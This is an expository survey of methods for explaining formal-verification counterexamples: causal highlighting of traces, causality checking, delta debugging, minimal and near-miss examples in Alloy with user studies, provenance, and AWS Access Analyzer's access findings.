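On G (a ∧ b ∧ c), the "always" rule stops at step 1, the "and" rule visits all three signals, and the algorithm marks each one. On the transaction trace, the "always" rule goes to step 2, where the rewritten formula is an "or" of four parts: START is on, STATUS_VALID is on, END is off, or the "until" condition holds from the next step. All four are false, so the algorithm marks the three signals and follows the "until" to steps 3 and 4. At step 3 it marks READY but not STATUS_VALID, because only READY is off.

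The algorithm's running time is linear in the length of the trace and in the length of the formula. To achieve this speed, it over-approximates the set of causes, so it marks every cause but may also mark values that are not causes. Beer and colleagues give the example a U (b U c), which means that a holds until a point from which b holds until c. At step 1 only a is true, and at step 2 nothing is. The algorithm marks five values, including b at step 1, which is not a cause. Making b true at step 1 could prevent the failure only if b or c were also true at step 2. But then the formula would no longer fail even with b false at step 1, since a holds at step 1 and b U c could begin at step 2.

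This is the safer kind of error for the reader. An engineer who ignores the unmarked values cannot miss a cause of the first failure, while a superfluous dot wastes some attention. The error also seems to be rare. Beer and colleagues report that the algorithm is accurate on most real examples, and Chockler later wrote that it is accurate on all but contrived ones.

The published test covers three formulas based on real specifications, and the dots were exact on all three:

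| Specification | Short trace | 1,000 cycles | 5,000 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several conditions within one cycle | under 1 second | under 2 seconds | under 2 seconds |
| If P1 is active, P2 is eventually active | under 1 second | under 2 seconds | 20 seconds |
| START, END and STATUS_VALID | under 1 second | 70 seconds | not reported |

Seventy seconds is a long wait for an interactive tool. The time for the second formula also grew at least tenfold when the trace became five times as long, a faster increase than the theory predicts.

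Beer and colleagues also compare the dots with minimal unsat cores. A minimal unsat core is a subset of constraints that contradict one another, where removing any one ends the contradiction. For G (a ∧ b ∧ c) there are three minimal cores, one for each signal, because a single false value is enough to violate the specification. An engineer who saw only the core for a would make a true and find that the specification still failed. The dots show all three values at once. But if a trace violates "every request gets an answer at the next step" twice, the dots mark only the first violation, although there is a core for each.

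The evidence that the dots help people is thin. Beer and colleagues write that users find the dots helpful and that the dots substantially speed up understanding, but they don't report measured reading times or the number of users. Chockler reports that users of RuleBase PE rely on the feature extensively. Regular use by professionals is some evidence that the dots help, but it doesn't show how much time they save or how often they mislead.

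A similar analysis can produce sentences instead of dots. *Computer Says No* (Wickström, 2025) describes an error reporter for temporal logic that grew out of Quickstrom, a tool for testing web applications. When a formula is false, the reporter keeps a tree of only the parts that made it false and translates the tree into English, with values from the trace. According to one sample message, B must always be greater than C, "but B=13 and C=15 in state 6". However, the formula printed above that message requires B to be *less* than C, which 13 and 15 satisfy. Either the formula or the sentence has the comparison reversed, and a reader who saw only the sentence could not tell.

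### From the trace to the system

In the counterexample for the two traffic lights, the algorithm would mark two values at step 4, the green north light and the green east light. It would leave the pedestrian button unmarked, which is helpful. But it would also leave out the cars that arrive at step 2 and the two ready lights at step 3, and an engineer needs those to work out that the first rule is at fault.

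The dots also depend on changes that the system may be unable to make. Switching the north light to "not green" at step 4 repairs the trace, but the controller can't produce that repaired trace, because a ready light always turns green. Groce's tool avoids this problem by comparing the failure with a successful run that the program can produce. IBM's tool can't do this because it doesn't analyze the circuit, but that also lets it work with any model checker, and even on simulation traces, regardless of the circuit's size. It explains precisely why the formula is false on this trace, but someone who knows the design still has to find out why the system behaved that way.

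Leitner-Fischer and Leue (2012), in *Causality Checking for Complex System Models*, make this objection using the example of a railway crossing. The specification forbids a train and a car from being on the crossing at the same time. The dots would mark "train on crossing" and "car on crossing", which is correct but obvious, and doesn't explain how both came to be there.

Their alternative, causality checking, looks for causes among the events of the whole model. While a model checker explores the possible runs, their tool, SpinCause, sorts them into good ones and bad ones. In one bad run a train approaches, a car approaches, the gate fails, the car enters the crossing and the train enters. The tool handles it in three steps:

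1. It checks that no other bad run consists of only some of these events. If one did, the extra events would be unnecessary.
2. It looks for good runs that contain the same events in the same order plus something else. There is one in which the car leaves before the train enters, so the fact that the car did *not* leave is part of the cause.
3. It compares bad runs that contain the same events in a different order. The collision happens whether the train or the car approaches first, so that order is not part of the cause.

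The model of the crossing has 47 bad runs, which the tool reduces to two explanations. In one, the gate fails and the car is still on the crossing when the train enters. In the other, the gate works but closes after the car has driven onto the crossing, and the train arrives before the car can leave. The second explanation reveals a flaw in the procedure rather than a broken part, and an engineer who saw only a counterexample with a failed gate could easily overlook it.

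Leitner-Fischer and Leue also applied the method to an airbag controller whose architecture came from the supplier TRW Automotive, where the hazard was an airbag firing without a crash. The model has 155,464 states and 20,300 bad runs, and SpinCause summarised the bad runs in a diagram with five paths. One path consists of a single fault, and another needs two faults in a particular order, which a reader would otherwise have to discover by comparing thousands of runs.

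The full causality check takes far more computing than marking the dots. Searching the airbag model without the check took about one second and 26 megabytes of memory. With it, the search took 195 seconds and 3.5 gigabytes, even using the better of two search strategies. The method also covers only violations in which the system reaches an unsafe state, so it could not explain why a driver waits forever. Its explanations consist of events, so for the traffic lights it would describe a pattern of arriving cars and not the faulty rule.

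### Violations that need two runs

For some specifications, the cause is a signal that the formula never mentions. Coenen, Dachselt and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Hyperproperty Violations*, study specifications that relate several runs to one another. One of them, observational determinism, requires any two runs with the same public inputs to have the same public outputs. If a system violates it, an outsider may be able to infer something about the secret inputs. The counterexample is a pair of runs. In their example there are no public inputs, so the public outputs should always match:

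| Step | Run 1: secret input | Run 1: public output | Run 2: secret input | Run 2: public output | Run 2 without its first secret input: public output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | off | yes | off | off |
| 2 | no | on | yes | off | on |
| 3 | no | on | no | on | off |

The outputs differ at step 2 because of the secret input at step 1. An older tool, HyperVis, highlights the two outputs but not the secret input, because it considers only signals that appear in the formula. IBM's dots are also limited to those signals.

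The simple test does not confirm this. Removing the first secret input from run 2 makes the outputs agree at step 2, but they now disagree at step 3. The second secret input, which had no effect in the real run, takes over as the cause, as Billy's rock would have. Coenen and colleagues therefore keep the public output at step 3 fixed at its actual value, "on". The two runs then agree, and the first secret input counts as a cause by itself. Without this contingency, the explanation would also have to include the second input.

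Their program needs the system as well as the runs, because it has to work out what would have happened under different conditions. On six small examples, it found all the causes in 0.06 to 1.5 seconds. Searching for contingencies takes exponential time in the worst case, but most of the examples needed no contingencies.

### Reasons that guarantee the outcome

Readers sometimes want something other than the actual cause. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe contrast actual causes with what they call sufficient reasons, the sets of events that force an outcome. Suzy's throw is the actual cause of the broken bottle, so she is to blame. But either throw would have been enough to break it, so each is a minimal sufficient reason. Someone who wants to protect the bottle needs to know about both.

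Likewise, a repair that removes one minimal sufficient reason does not avoid the outcome if others remain. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe prove that any minimal change to the inputs that avoids the outcome must alter at least one event in every minimal sufficient reason.

Sometimes no minimal set of events exists. Suppose user 1 of their biased arbiter makes a request at every step, and we want to know why user 1 keeps getting grants forever. Any infinite collection of these requests is a sufficient reason. But we can always drop the earliest request and the rest are still enough, so no collection is minimal. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe solve this by allowing the reason to be a property of the run, in this case "user 1 makes requests again and again".

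They show that there is always exactly one most general property of this kind. It describes all the input sequences that lead to the outcome, so it is the same for every trace that shows the outcome. It therefore explains the system, whereas the red dots explain a single trace. An automaton, which is a diagram of states and transitions, represents the property, so the property is only as readable as that diagram. In six small tests the automaton had between one and four states, and the prototype computed it in about 13 milliseconds or less. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe had written each test system into the program by hand, and they do not report how large the automaton becomes for an industrial design.

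## Minimal counterexamples and proof fragments tested on students

Minimization cuts a counterexample down to the parts that matter, whereas IBM's red dots mark those parts and leave the rest of the trace in place. When researchers at Brown University and Worcester Polytechnic Institute gave minimal counterexamples to a class of students, most of the students switched them off, even though having less to read should help someone find the fault sooner.

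### Shrinking an input that crashes a program

In July 1999 the developers of the Mozilla web browser had more than 370 bug reports that nobody had simplified. They asked volunteers to cut each one down until every remaining part was necessary to reproduce the failure. *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) describes delta debugging, which automates this work. The method needs only a failing input and a test that reruns the program and checks whether the same failure occurs.

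An earlier version of the paper, Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, explains the algorithm with an input of eight pieces that fails only if pieces 1, 7 and 8 are all present. The algorithm tests each half, then smaller chunks, and then the whole input with one chunk missing. Whenever a smaller input still fails, the algorithm continues from that input.

| Pieces kept | Does it still fail? | What the algorithm does next |
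|---|---|---|
| 1 2 3 4, then 5 6 7 8 | no, neither | cuts the input into quarters |
| each quarter alone | no, none | removes one quarter at a time |
| 3 4 5 6 7 8 | no | puts 1 and 2 back |
| 1 2 5 6 7 8 | yes | drops 3 and 4 for good |
| 1 2 7 8 | yes | drops 5 and 6, then tries single pieces |
| 2 7 8 | no | puts 1 back |
| 1 7 8 | yes | drops 2 |
| 7 8, then 1 8, then 1 7 | no, none | stops with 1 7 8 |

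In the Mozilla case study, the program reduced 95 user actions to 3 and an 896-line web page to one line. This took 139 test runs and 35 minutes. The program then removed single characters until only the tag `<SELECT>`, which puts a selection list on a page, was left.

The result is "1-minimal", meaning that removing any single piece makes the failure disappear, but removing two pieces at once might still leave a failing input. Suppose a program crashes on any input whose brackets pair up correctly, and the failing input is "(())". The brackets don't pair up in either half, in any single character, or in any input with one character removed. The algorithm therefore returns all four characters, although "()" also crashes the program. To be sure of finding the smallest failing input, it might have to try all 2ⁿ subsets of n pieces.

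Zeller also describes a variant that looks for a small difference between a working input and a failing one, as Groce's tool does for program runs. On the Mozilla line, it needed only seven tests to find a one-character difference, the opening `<`. This answer is shorter than `<SELECT>` but less helpful, because any tag becomes plain text without its opening bracket, and a crash caused by another tag would give much the same answer.

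### Minimal examples in Alloy

The student experiments used Alloy, a model finder, which searches for examples that satisfy a specification, up to a size limit the user sets. If the user also states a property that should hold, Alloy searches those examples for a counterexample. Without a property, it shows examples that the specification allows.

The first example Alloy shows depends on the internals of its solver. In *Aluminum*, Nelson, Saghafi and colleagues (2013) therefore modified Alloy to show only minimal examples, which contain no more than the specification requires. Users can add facts to an example and see what follows from them.

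One example is smaller than another if its facts are a subset of the other's. The specification "p or q" has two minimal examples, one with only p and one with only q. A maximal example contains as much as the specification and the size limit allow, in this case both p and q.

This test is stricter than the one in delta debugging, which only checks the effect of removing parts one at a time. *The Power of “Why” and “Why Not”* (Nelson, Danas and colleagues, 2017) gives the specification "p holds exactly when q does, and r holds". If p, q and r are all true, removing any one of them breaks the specification. But p and q can be removed together, so only the example with r alone is minimal.

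### The garbage-collection task

Danas, Nelson and colleagues (2017) ran the first studies for *User Studies of Principled Model Finder Output* in "Logic for Systems", an upper-level course at Brown. More than 60 of the roughly 70 students took part at the end of their lab sessions.

The students first specified reference counting, a scheme for reclaiming memory that a program no longer uses. The scheme counts the references to each memory cell and frees the cell when the count reaches zero. It fails when references form a cycle. If cells A and B refer to each other, both counts stay at 1 even after the program has lost access to them. A cell that refers to itself causes the same problem.

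Alloy then showed the students counterexamples to the claim that the scheme frees every unreachable cell, and they had to write a rule that excludes such cases. An ideal answer says, for every cell m in every state s:

`m not in m.^(s.references)`

The symbol ^ means "follow one or more references", so the rule forbids cycles of any length. Without it, the rule would only forbid a cell from referring directly to itself.

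One group of students saw only minimal counterexamples and the other saw only maximal ones. Students could switch back to ordinary Alloy, and Danas and colleagues counted those who did as dropouts.

| | Minimal counterexamples | Maximal counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Students at the start | 35 | 25 |
| Switched back to ordinary Alloy | 28 | 10 |
| Stayed | 7 | 15 |
| Of those, excluded all cycles (correct) | 3 | 2 |
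| Excluded only self-references | 3 | 5 |
| Proposed an irrelevant rule | 1 | 8 |

The minimal counterexamples drew attention only to cells that refer to themselves. Each one was correct and contained nothing superfluous, so it proved that the scheme fails. But the students had to exclude a whole class of failures, and the example showed only the simplest member of that class. Half of those who wrote a relevant rule covered the example but missed the longer cycles. A cycle of two cells can also be minimal under the subset definition, since it contains no self-reference, but a reader who is shown a self-reference has little reason to look for such a cycle.

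The maximal counterexamples should have avoided this, because the first one also contained cycles of two and three cells. But it contained three self-references too, and these stood out. Alloy drew each two-cell cycle as one line with an arrowhead at both ends, which is easy to mistake for a single reference. Readers could find a longer cycle only by following the arrows from cell to cell. Danas and colleagues suspect the drawing misled this group.

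The clearest result is that four in five students abandoned the minimal counterexamples, while two in five abandoned the maximal ones. Many said in the lab that the output frustrated them. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, although everyone in a lab section received the same output and students in a section may have influenced one another.

The success rates are much weaker evidence. With so few people, the difference between three out of seven and two out of fifteen could easily be luck, and the seven who stayed may have been unusually patient. Among everyone who started, the rates are almost the same, at 3 of 35 and 2 of 25. Danas and colleagues also don't report how the 38 dropouts did with ordinary Alloy, so the study can't show that minimal counterexamples are worse than arbitrary ones. *User Evaluation Framework for Model Finding Research*, a 2016 thesis from Worcester Polytechnic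 Institute, had already found in crowdsourced studies that minimal counterexamples help in some specific cases and do harm in others.

### Unsat cores, provenance and Kitty Bacon

The same course tested two ways of pointing to parts of the specification instead of shrinking the example. One was the unsat core, a few constraints that already contradict one another. Alloy can highlight them when no example exists, and the user can ignore the rest of the specification.

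The other was provenance, the parts of a specification that force a particular fact in a displayed example. It comes from Amalgam, an extension of Alloy that Nelson, Danas and colleagues built so that users could ask "why?" and "why not?" about an example. Amalgam first checks whether a fact is "locally necessary", meaning that changing this fact alone would violate the specification. If so, it looks for the reasons. For a specification T, an example M and a fact L, a provenance is a set of statements α₁, …, αₙ with

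T ∪ {α₁, …, αₙ} ⊨ L

L holds in every example within the size limit that satisfies both T and the statements. Each statement must be true in M and in a copy of M where only L has changed. Requiring the statements to be true in the copy rules out circular answers such as "L holds because L holds".

Suppose a tree has two connected nodes, and a node is blue exactly when it has at most one neighbour. If a user asks why the first node is blue, Amalgam gives two provenances. One is that every node must have a colour, and the other is that this node has only one neighbour. Both are correct, and which one helps depends on what the user wanted to know. Most facts in the specifications that Nelson and colleagues tried had only one or two provenances, but the existence of a single packet in a network specification had 41.

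Provenance can also expose something that a specification wrongly forbids. Suppose a user wants to allow nodes with an edge to themselves and deletes the rule against such loops. The rule against longer cycles still forbids loops in any tree of two or more nodes, because it relies on the unstated assumption that neighbours are different nodes. Ordinary Alloy would display one correct tree after another, and the user would have to notice that none of the larger ones had a loop. Amalgam can show on the first two-node tree that a loop is impossible and highlight the rule responsible.

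The specification for the student test was a feline version of the game that links actors to Kevin Bacon. Every cat has a friend and friendship is mutual. Three further parts matter for the result:

- NoSelfFriendship states that no cat is its own friend.
- ConnectionsOf defines a cat's connections as its friends, their friends and so on, up to a fixed number of steps. The definition also takes Kitty Bacon out of his own group.
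- CoolCatClub states that the members of the club are exactly Kitty Bacon's connections.

The students asked for an example with Kitty Bacon in the club and found none. The club admits only his connections, and he is not one of them because he is not his own friend. The best repair defines the club as Kitty Bacon's connections plus Kitty Bacon himself. Danas and colleagues also offered two worse repairs. One allowed cats to be their own friends, and the other added Kitty Bacon to his own connections, which spoiled a definition that students had needed earlier in the lab.

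One group of 28 students saw the unsat core, which highlighted all three parts. The other 35 saw an example in which Kitty Bacon was not in the club and asked Amalgam why. Amalgam returned two provenances, one highlighting ConnectionsOf and CoolCatClub and the other only CoolCatClub. All the students explained the problem in their own words, blaming as many parts as they liked, and then chose at most one repair.

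| Part of the specification | Core: blamed it | Core: chose to change it | Provenance: blamed it | Provenance: chose to change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoolCatClub (the best repair) | 18 (64%) | 22 (79%) | 20 (57%) | 23 (66%) |
| ConnectionsOf (harmful) | 27 (96%) | 0 | 21 (60%) | 6 (17%) |
| NoSelfFriendship (harmful) | 14 (50%) | 1 (4%) | 9 (26%) | 0 |
| No repair chosen | – | 5 (18%) | – | 6 (17%) |

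Danas and colleagues had expected provenance to do better because it highlights less. It did keep students from blaming the rule on self-friendship, but six of the 35 students with provenance chose to change the definition of connections, while none of the 28 with the core did. They suspect that the core's extra highlight helped by reminding students that no cat may be its own friend, so students could see that making Kitty Bacon his own connection would clash with another rule.

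If the two kinds of output were equally good, a split as lopsided as six to none would still occur about 3% of the time. That is suggestive, but the researchers had not predicted this pattern. The difference in correct repairs, 79% against 66%, could easily be due to chance. The study also had no group without highlights, so neither output can be compared with a baseline.

### Crowd workers did better with provenance

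To reach more people, Danas and colleagues recruited workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They translated two simple specifications into English and presented them as logic puzzles. One described an address book in which a chain of aliases must not lead to a dead end, and the other described a grade book in which a student must not both take a course and help to grade it. The workers first practised by sorting examples by whether they obeyed the rules. The analysis includes only the 192 of 320 workers who did well enough at this.

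The workers then saw a forbidden situation, with either a core or a provenance highlighted, and had to name the rule that forbade it.

| Specification | Correct with the core | Correct with provenance |
|---|---|---|
| Address book | 9 of 49 (18%) | 25 of 46 (54%) |
| Grade book | 23 of 53 (43%) | 32 of 44 (73%) |

Both differences are statistically significant, and they favour the output that had led some students to a bad repair. But the workers only had to find the rule responsible for one situation, which is easier with a shorter list of candidates. The students had to change the specification without breaking something else, and seeing the neighbouring rules helps with that. This difference in tasks would explain both results, but no one has tested it directly, and the two groups also differed in training and in whether they read English or Alloy.

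Even with provenance, the workers did not do well. In the address book, provenance highlighted exactly one rule, but 21 of the 46 workers picked a different one. Some wrote comments showing that they actually blamed the rule they picked and had not just suspected a trick.

Danas and colleagues would have liked to test experts. They handed out more than a hundred short surveys at a conference attended by Alloy specialists and received two replies. (A later study at Bosch did recruit professional engineers.)

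In a follow-up at Brown, *What You See Is Not Always What You Get*, Reyes Gonzalez (2021) studied the simpler half of Amalgam, which marks the necessary facts but doesn't give reasons. The study repeated the Kitty Bacon lab, but the logging software lost most of the records from the group with the marks. All 29 students with usable records from the group without marks found the right repair. However, they had seen a correct example before they started, so their success is weak evidence about the earlier highlights.

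Reyes Gonzalez then asked crowd workers to work out the rules of an invented social network. One group saw eight plain examples. The other saw four of the same examples, each with two extra diagrams, one marking what could not be removed and the other what could not be added. On average, the first group judged 6.3 of eight possible rules correctly and the second 5.8. The marks clearly hurt performance on one rule: every diagram marked the owner's profile picture as necessary, yet only 11 of 25 workers with the marks concluded that the owner always has one, against all 19 without them. The diagram of impossible additions showed the owner with the picture set to "No" to mean that "No" was not allowed, and Reyes Gonzalez thinks that some workers read it as a fact. Workers who saw a redesigned version with clearer colours averaged 5.6. Since the marked groups saw half as many examples, the studies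 can't separate the effect of the marks from the effect of seeing fewer examples.

### Examples that break one rule

The students in the garbage-collection task generalised too narrowly from what they saw. Research on learning suggests that people find the boundary of a concept more easily when they see cases on both sides of it. Dyer, Nelson and colleagues therefore tested whether a model finder should also show examples that violate the specification (*Applying Cognitive Principles to Model-Finding Output*, 2022).

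The participants never saw the specification. They looked at examples and tried to infer its rules. In one specification, called FeedingRitual, imaginary creatures called blobs eat and sing to one another under four rules:

1. Exactly two blobs are eating.
2. A blob sings to at most one other blob.
3. If a blob is singing and eating, the blob it sings to is eating too.
4. Blobs never sing in a circle.

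Simply asking the solver for any example that violates the specification would not work well. The result might break several rules at once, or it might be nonsense, such as a blob that is also food. Dyer and colleagues instead broke one rule at a time. If the rules are C₁ to Cₙ, a near miss for rule i satisfies

C₁ ∧ … ∧ Cᵢ₋₁ ∧ ¬Cᵢ ∧ Cᵢ₊₁ ∧ … ∧ Cₙ

A picture would be a near miss for the first rule if three blobs were eating and everything else was correct. For the blob specifications, a solver also kept each near miss as close as possible to a valid example.

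There were seven ways of displaying the examples. The usual one shows a single valid example at a time. Two others showed three or six valid examples side by side. A fourth showed examples one at a time, but every third was a near miss, labelled as invalid. Two more put valid examples and near misses side by side, and the last added a button that turned the near miss into a very similar valid example. Nearly every display used twelve examples, because usage records showed that students using Alloy rarely looked at more.

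Dyer and colleagues recruited 848 people through the crowdsourcing site Prolific, which left about 30 for each display and specification after they had removed people who weren't engaging with the task. Each participant then sorted eight new examples into valid and invalid. The fairest test of near misses compares the two displays that show one example at a time:

| Specification | Valid only: average score | With near misses: average score | Valid only: perfect scores | With near misses: perfect scores |
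|---|---|---|---|---|
| FeedingRitual | 69% | 77% | 1 | 8 |
| FamilyDinner | 69% | 84% | 1 | 9 |
| SpaceTravel | 72% | 76% | 4 of 30 | 5 of 25 |

The near misses helped with all three specifications, although only the FamilyDinner difference is statistically significant by itself. Participants who made a mistake could study the examples again and retake the test. The groups with only valid examples then caught up on two of the specifications, averaging 78% on FeedingRitual and 77% on SpaceTravel. Near misses may therefore mainly save time. They also made no clear difference to a final test in which participants had to pick the four real rules from a list of eight.

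Showing several valid examples at once had no visible effect. Mixing valid examples and near misses on one screen gave much the same results as showing near misses one at a time. The button lowered scores on FeedingRitual and made little difference on FamilyDinner, but on SpaceTravel, the most complex of the three, the group that had it did best. The differences between groups on SpaceTravel were not significant, so this could be chance.

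Six students with Alloy experience thought aloud while working through similar tasks, two for each of three displays. They guessed which rule a near miss broke, then checked the guess against the valid examples. One participant switched between two flight plans until only the colour of a spaceship's transponder was left to explain, and the rule did concern that colour. Pairing a near miss with a valid example is like Groce's comparison of a failing run with the nearest successful one, except that the reader is looking for a rule instead of a fault.

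The students then tried a harder specification about the layout of a town, on which crowd workers had scored no better than guessing. The two who had the button each sorted seven of the eight new examples correctly at the first attempt, while the other four students got four or five right. Both students with the button did worse on their second attempt, and with two people per display these scores are only a hint. The students' comments are more informative. Those who saw three examples together assumed that someone had grouped them to illustrate one rule and looked for it, but the examples in a group did not necessarily have anything in common. A tool that groups examples arbitrarily can therefore lead readers to look for patterns that aren't there.

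In FeedingRitual, 30 of 224 participants inferred rules from the blobs' positions on the screen, although those positions had no meaning.

FamilyDinner and FeedingRitual are also the same specification in different words. FeedingRitual's "sings to" becomes "is the parent of" in FamilyDinner, and eating becomes cooking. A solver treats the two identically, but people shown near misses averaged 84% on FamilyDinner and 77% on FeedingRitual. This is probably because everyone already knows that nobody can be their own ancestor, whereas two blobs could sing to each other. Reducing a specification to its logic can therefore remove familiar knowledge that readers would have used to reason about it.

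Dyer and colleagues call their findings preliminary. Someone using Alloy would normally have the specification at hand, and each test specification had only four target rules to break. With hundreds of rules, a tool would have to decide which near misses deserve the reader's time. (Other researchers have tried to summarise many behaviours at once instead of choosing among single cases.)

### Later work at Brown

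The Brown group has since worked on the drawings. In *Grounded Language Design for Lightweight Diagramming for Formal Methods*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2024) examined 58 student projects from the university's formal methods course. Of these, 47 included custom pictures, and 41 used the relative position of objects to convey meaning, which the default drawings do not do. In a survey, one student called the default graphs "essentially useless for more than 10 or so atoms", where an atom is a single object in the example.

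Prasad and colleagues built Cope and Drag, a small diagramming language that lets users specify, for instance, that a left child belongs to the left of its parent. They report that the resulting diagrams are more effective than the default ones. This makes the 2017 results harder to interpret, since some of the students' trouble with minimal and maximal counterexamples may have come from the arrows in the diagrams rather than the choice of example.

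The group's newest study, *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026), presents PICK, a tool for checking formal text written by AI. A developer who asks a language model for a temporal logic formula may not be able to read it well enough to notice a mistake, so PICK has the user rate concrete scenarios.

Suppose the request is "the east light must not turn green before the north light". The formula ¬e U n also requires the north light to turn green eventually, while a weaker formula would allow it to stay red. The two formulas look similar, but a run in which both lights stay red forever satisfies only the weaker one. A user can choose between them by saying whether that run is acceptable, without reading either formula.

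PICK works for temporal logic, access-control policies and regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. In experiments by Prasad and colleagues, it was a significant improvement over showing users the candidate expressions. It also helped users notice when none of the candidates matched what they wanted, and the ratings sometimes showed that they had not been clear about what that was.

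## Summaries of many behaviours: Amazon's access-policy findings

Minimal examples and near misses show a reader one case at a time. Someone who wants to know everything a system allows needs a description of many cases at once, which abstraction provides. Researchers first used abstraction to make a model checker's search manageable, and in that role it can produce false alarms.

### Coarse models and false alarms

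When a design has too many states to explore, a tool can merge similar states and check the smaller, coarser model. *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) illustrates the risk with a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. The coarse model merges green and yellow into one state, "go". Because green leads to yellow and yellow leads to red, "go" can lead either to itself or to red.

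Every run of the real light is also a run of the coarse model, with less detail, so any specification that holds for all runs of the coarse model also holds for the real light. For example, "the light always leaves red eventually" holds for the coarse model and therefore for the real light. But the coarse model can violate a specification that the real light satisfies. It violates "the light always returns to red eventually" because it contains a run that starts at red and then stays at go forever. The real light has no such run, so this is a spurious counterexample.

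Clarke and colleagues remove spurious counterexamples in a loop:

1. Check the coarse model. If it satisfies the specification, stop, because the real system does too.
2. If there is a counterexample, try to match it step by step with a run of the real system. If the match succeeds, report the counterexample.
3. If the match fails, split the merged state at the step where it first fails, and start again.

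For the traffic light, "red, go, go" matches red, green, yellow, but a third "go" matches nothing. The tool splits "go" into green and yellow, and the specification then holds. In a large design, most merged states can stay merged. Two existing model checkers could not handle a Fujitsu chip design with about 10,000 lines of code, but this method found a subtle error in it after three rounds of splitting.

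The tool uses the coarse model to search but shows the engineer only one real trace, which may be as hard to read as any other. Amazon's tool instead gives the reader the coarse description.

### From "is this policy correct?" to "who has access?"

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing and storage. Its customers write policies that determine which requests can reach a resource, such as a "bucket" of stored files. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes Zelkova, a tool that translates a policy into logic and uses SMT solvers to check its properties. SMT solvers extend SAT solvers to numbers, text and other kinds of data.

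The hard part for customers is formulating the question. *Access Control Verification for Everyone* (Gacek, 2020) gives the example of a customer who wants to know whether anyone can reach a bucket from outside a certain private network. The customer has to write a second policy that allows everything from inside that network and nothing else, and then check with Zelkova whether the real policy is less permissive. This takes skill, and customers only get answers to the questions they think to ask.

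AWS launched IAM Access Analyzer in December 2019 to avoid this problem. As Backes, Berrueco and colleagues (2020) explain in *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*, the tool replaces the question "is this policy correct?" with "who has access?". It lists findings, such as "organisation 2 has access", and the customer decides whether each one is intended. The customer still supplies the specification this way, but doesn't have to write it. Users of PICK, the tool from Brown, also make judgements instead of writing formulas, but they judge single scenarios, whereas one Access Analyzer finding can cover billions of requests.

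### Working out the findings by hand

The example policy in the paper has three rules:

- Allow requests from network A or network B.
- Allow requests from organisation 2.
- Deny requests from network B unless they come from organisation 1.

AWS grants a request if at least one "allow" rule matches it and no "deny" rule does. The second rule seems to admit organisation 2 from anywhere, but the third blocks it on network B. A customer therefore can't check the policy one rule at a time. The combined effect is:

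| | Organisation 1 | Organisation 2 | Any other organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Network B | allowed | denied | denied |
| Any other network | denied | allowed | denied |

Listing individual requests is impractical, since there are 10¹² possible account numbers and 2¹²⁸ possible IPv6 addresses. Listing the table's five allowed cells would work here, but policies with more fields have far more cells, and the three cells for network A express a single fact.

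Access Analyzer starts with the broadest description, "anyone", and narrows it only where necessary. For each description, it uses Zelkova to check whether the policy allows any request that fits this description but none of the narrower ones. If so, the description becomes a finding. If not, Access Analyzer replaces it with narrower descriptions that each fix one more field.

| Description | Request that only this description covers | Does the policy allow it? | Result |
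|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | other network, other organisation | no | narrow it |
| Network A | network A, other organisation | yes | **finding** |
| Network B | network B, other organisation | no | narrow it |
| Organisation 1 | other network, organisation 1 | no | narrow it |
| Organisation 2 | other network, organisation 2 | yes | **finding** |
| Network B and organisation 1 | network B, organisation 1 | yes | **finding** |

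The tool skips "network A and organisation 1" because the finding for network A already covers it, and it skips the other combinations for similar reasons. It needs six questions instead of nine and reports three findings instead of five.

### Sound, precise and compact

Backes and colleagues prove that the algorithm's output always has three properties. Let P be the set of requests the policy allows, and let F₁, F₂ and F₃ be the sets the findings describe.

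- **Sound:** P ⊆ F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ F₃, so every allowed request fits at least one finding.
- **Precise:** each finding covers some allowed request that no narrower description covers.
- **Compact:** dropping any finding would shrink the set of requests that the list describes.

Because the list is sound, if every finding is acceptable, the whole policy is too. The customer can therefore review the findings one at a time.

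A "precise" finding can still include access that the policy denies. "Organisation 2 has access" also covers organisation 2 on network B, which the policy denies, as Backes and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. An exact finding would need an exception, but the tool uses only positive statements. Like the superfluous dots in IBM's tool, this is the safer kind of error for someone looking for unwanted access, but it could mislead a customer who needs to confirm that organisation 2 can get in from network B.

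A machine can also check the soundness of a finished summary, whoever wrote it. The solver looks for a request r that satisfies

Allowed(r) ∧ ¬F₁(r) ∧ ¬F₂(r) ∧ ¬F₃(r)

If no such request exists, the summary omits nothing. If someone deletes the third finding, the solver returns a request from organisation 1 on network B. The reader has to trust the solver and the translation of the policy into logic, but doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the summary.

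Backes and colleagues randomly picked 1,387 policies in actual use and evaluated the tool on the 165 that had at least ten possible findings. These policies ranged from 56 to 810 lines, with a median of 91. For 64% of them, the tool reported at most a fifth of the possible findings, and for 85% it reported at most half. With one exception, it took less than 0.43 seconds per finding. The median policy required questions about 22% of the possible findings, but 15% of the policies required questions about all of them.

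These figures compare the list's length with that of the longest possible list, so they don't show how easy it is to read. If 500 findings were possible, a list a fifth as long would still contain 100. The evaluation also involved no customers, so it can't show how often people recognise an unintended finding.

AWS advises customers to review every finding, archive the expected ones and continue until none are left. Any new finding then points to a recent change, which keeps later reviews short. However, an empty list doesn't show that the customer read the findings before archiving them.

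### Sorting all the violations into classes

Engineers with a faulty system need a similar overview of its failures. In the counterexample for the two traffic lights, cars arrive on both roads at once. An engineer might respond by giving north priority whenever cars are waiting at both red lights.

That repair isn't enough. Suppose a car reaches the north road one step before another reaches the east road. When the east light checks the north light, the north light is ready but not yet green, so the east light becomes ready one step later. The east light then turns green while traffic keeps the north light green.

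*Counterexample Classification* (Vick, Kang and Tripakis, 2021) presents a tool that would report both kinds of collision. The paper defines a class as a set of violating traces, and a classification as a finite list of classes that together contain every violating trace. Classes may overlap. An earlier paper, *Significant Diagnostic Counterexamples in Probabilistic Model Checking* (2008), groups similar runs for systems that involve chance, where a single counterexample consists of many runs.

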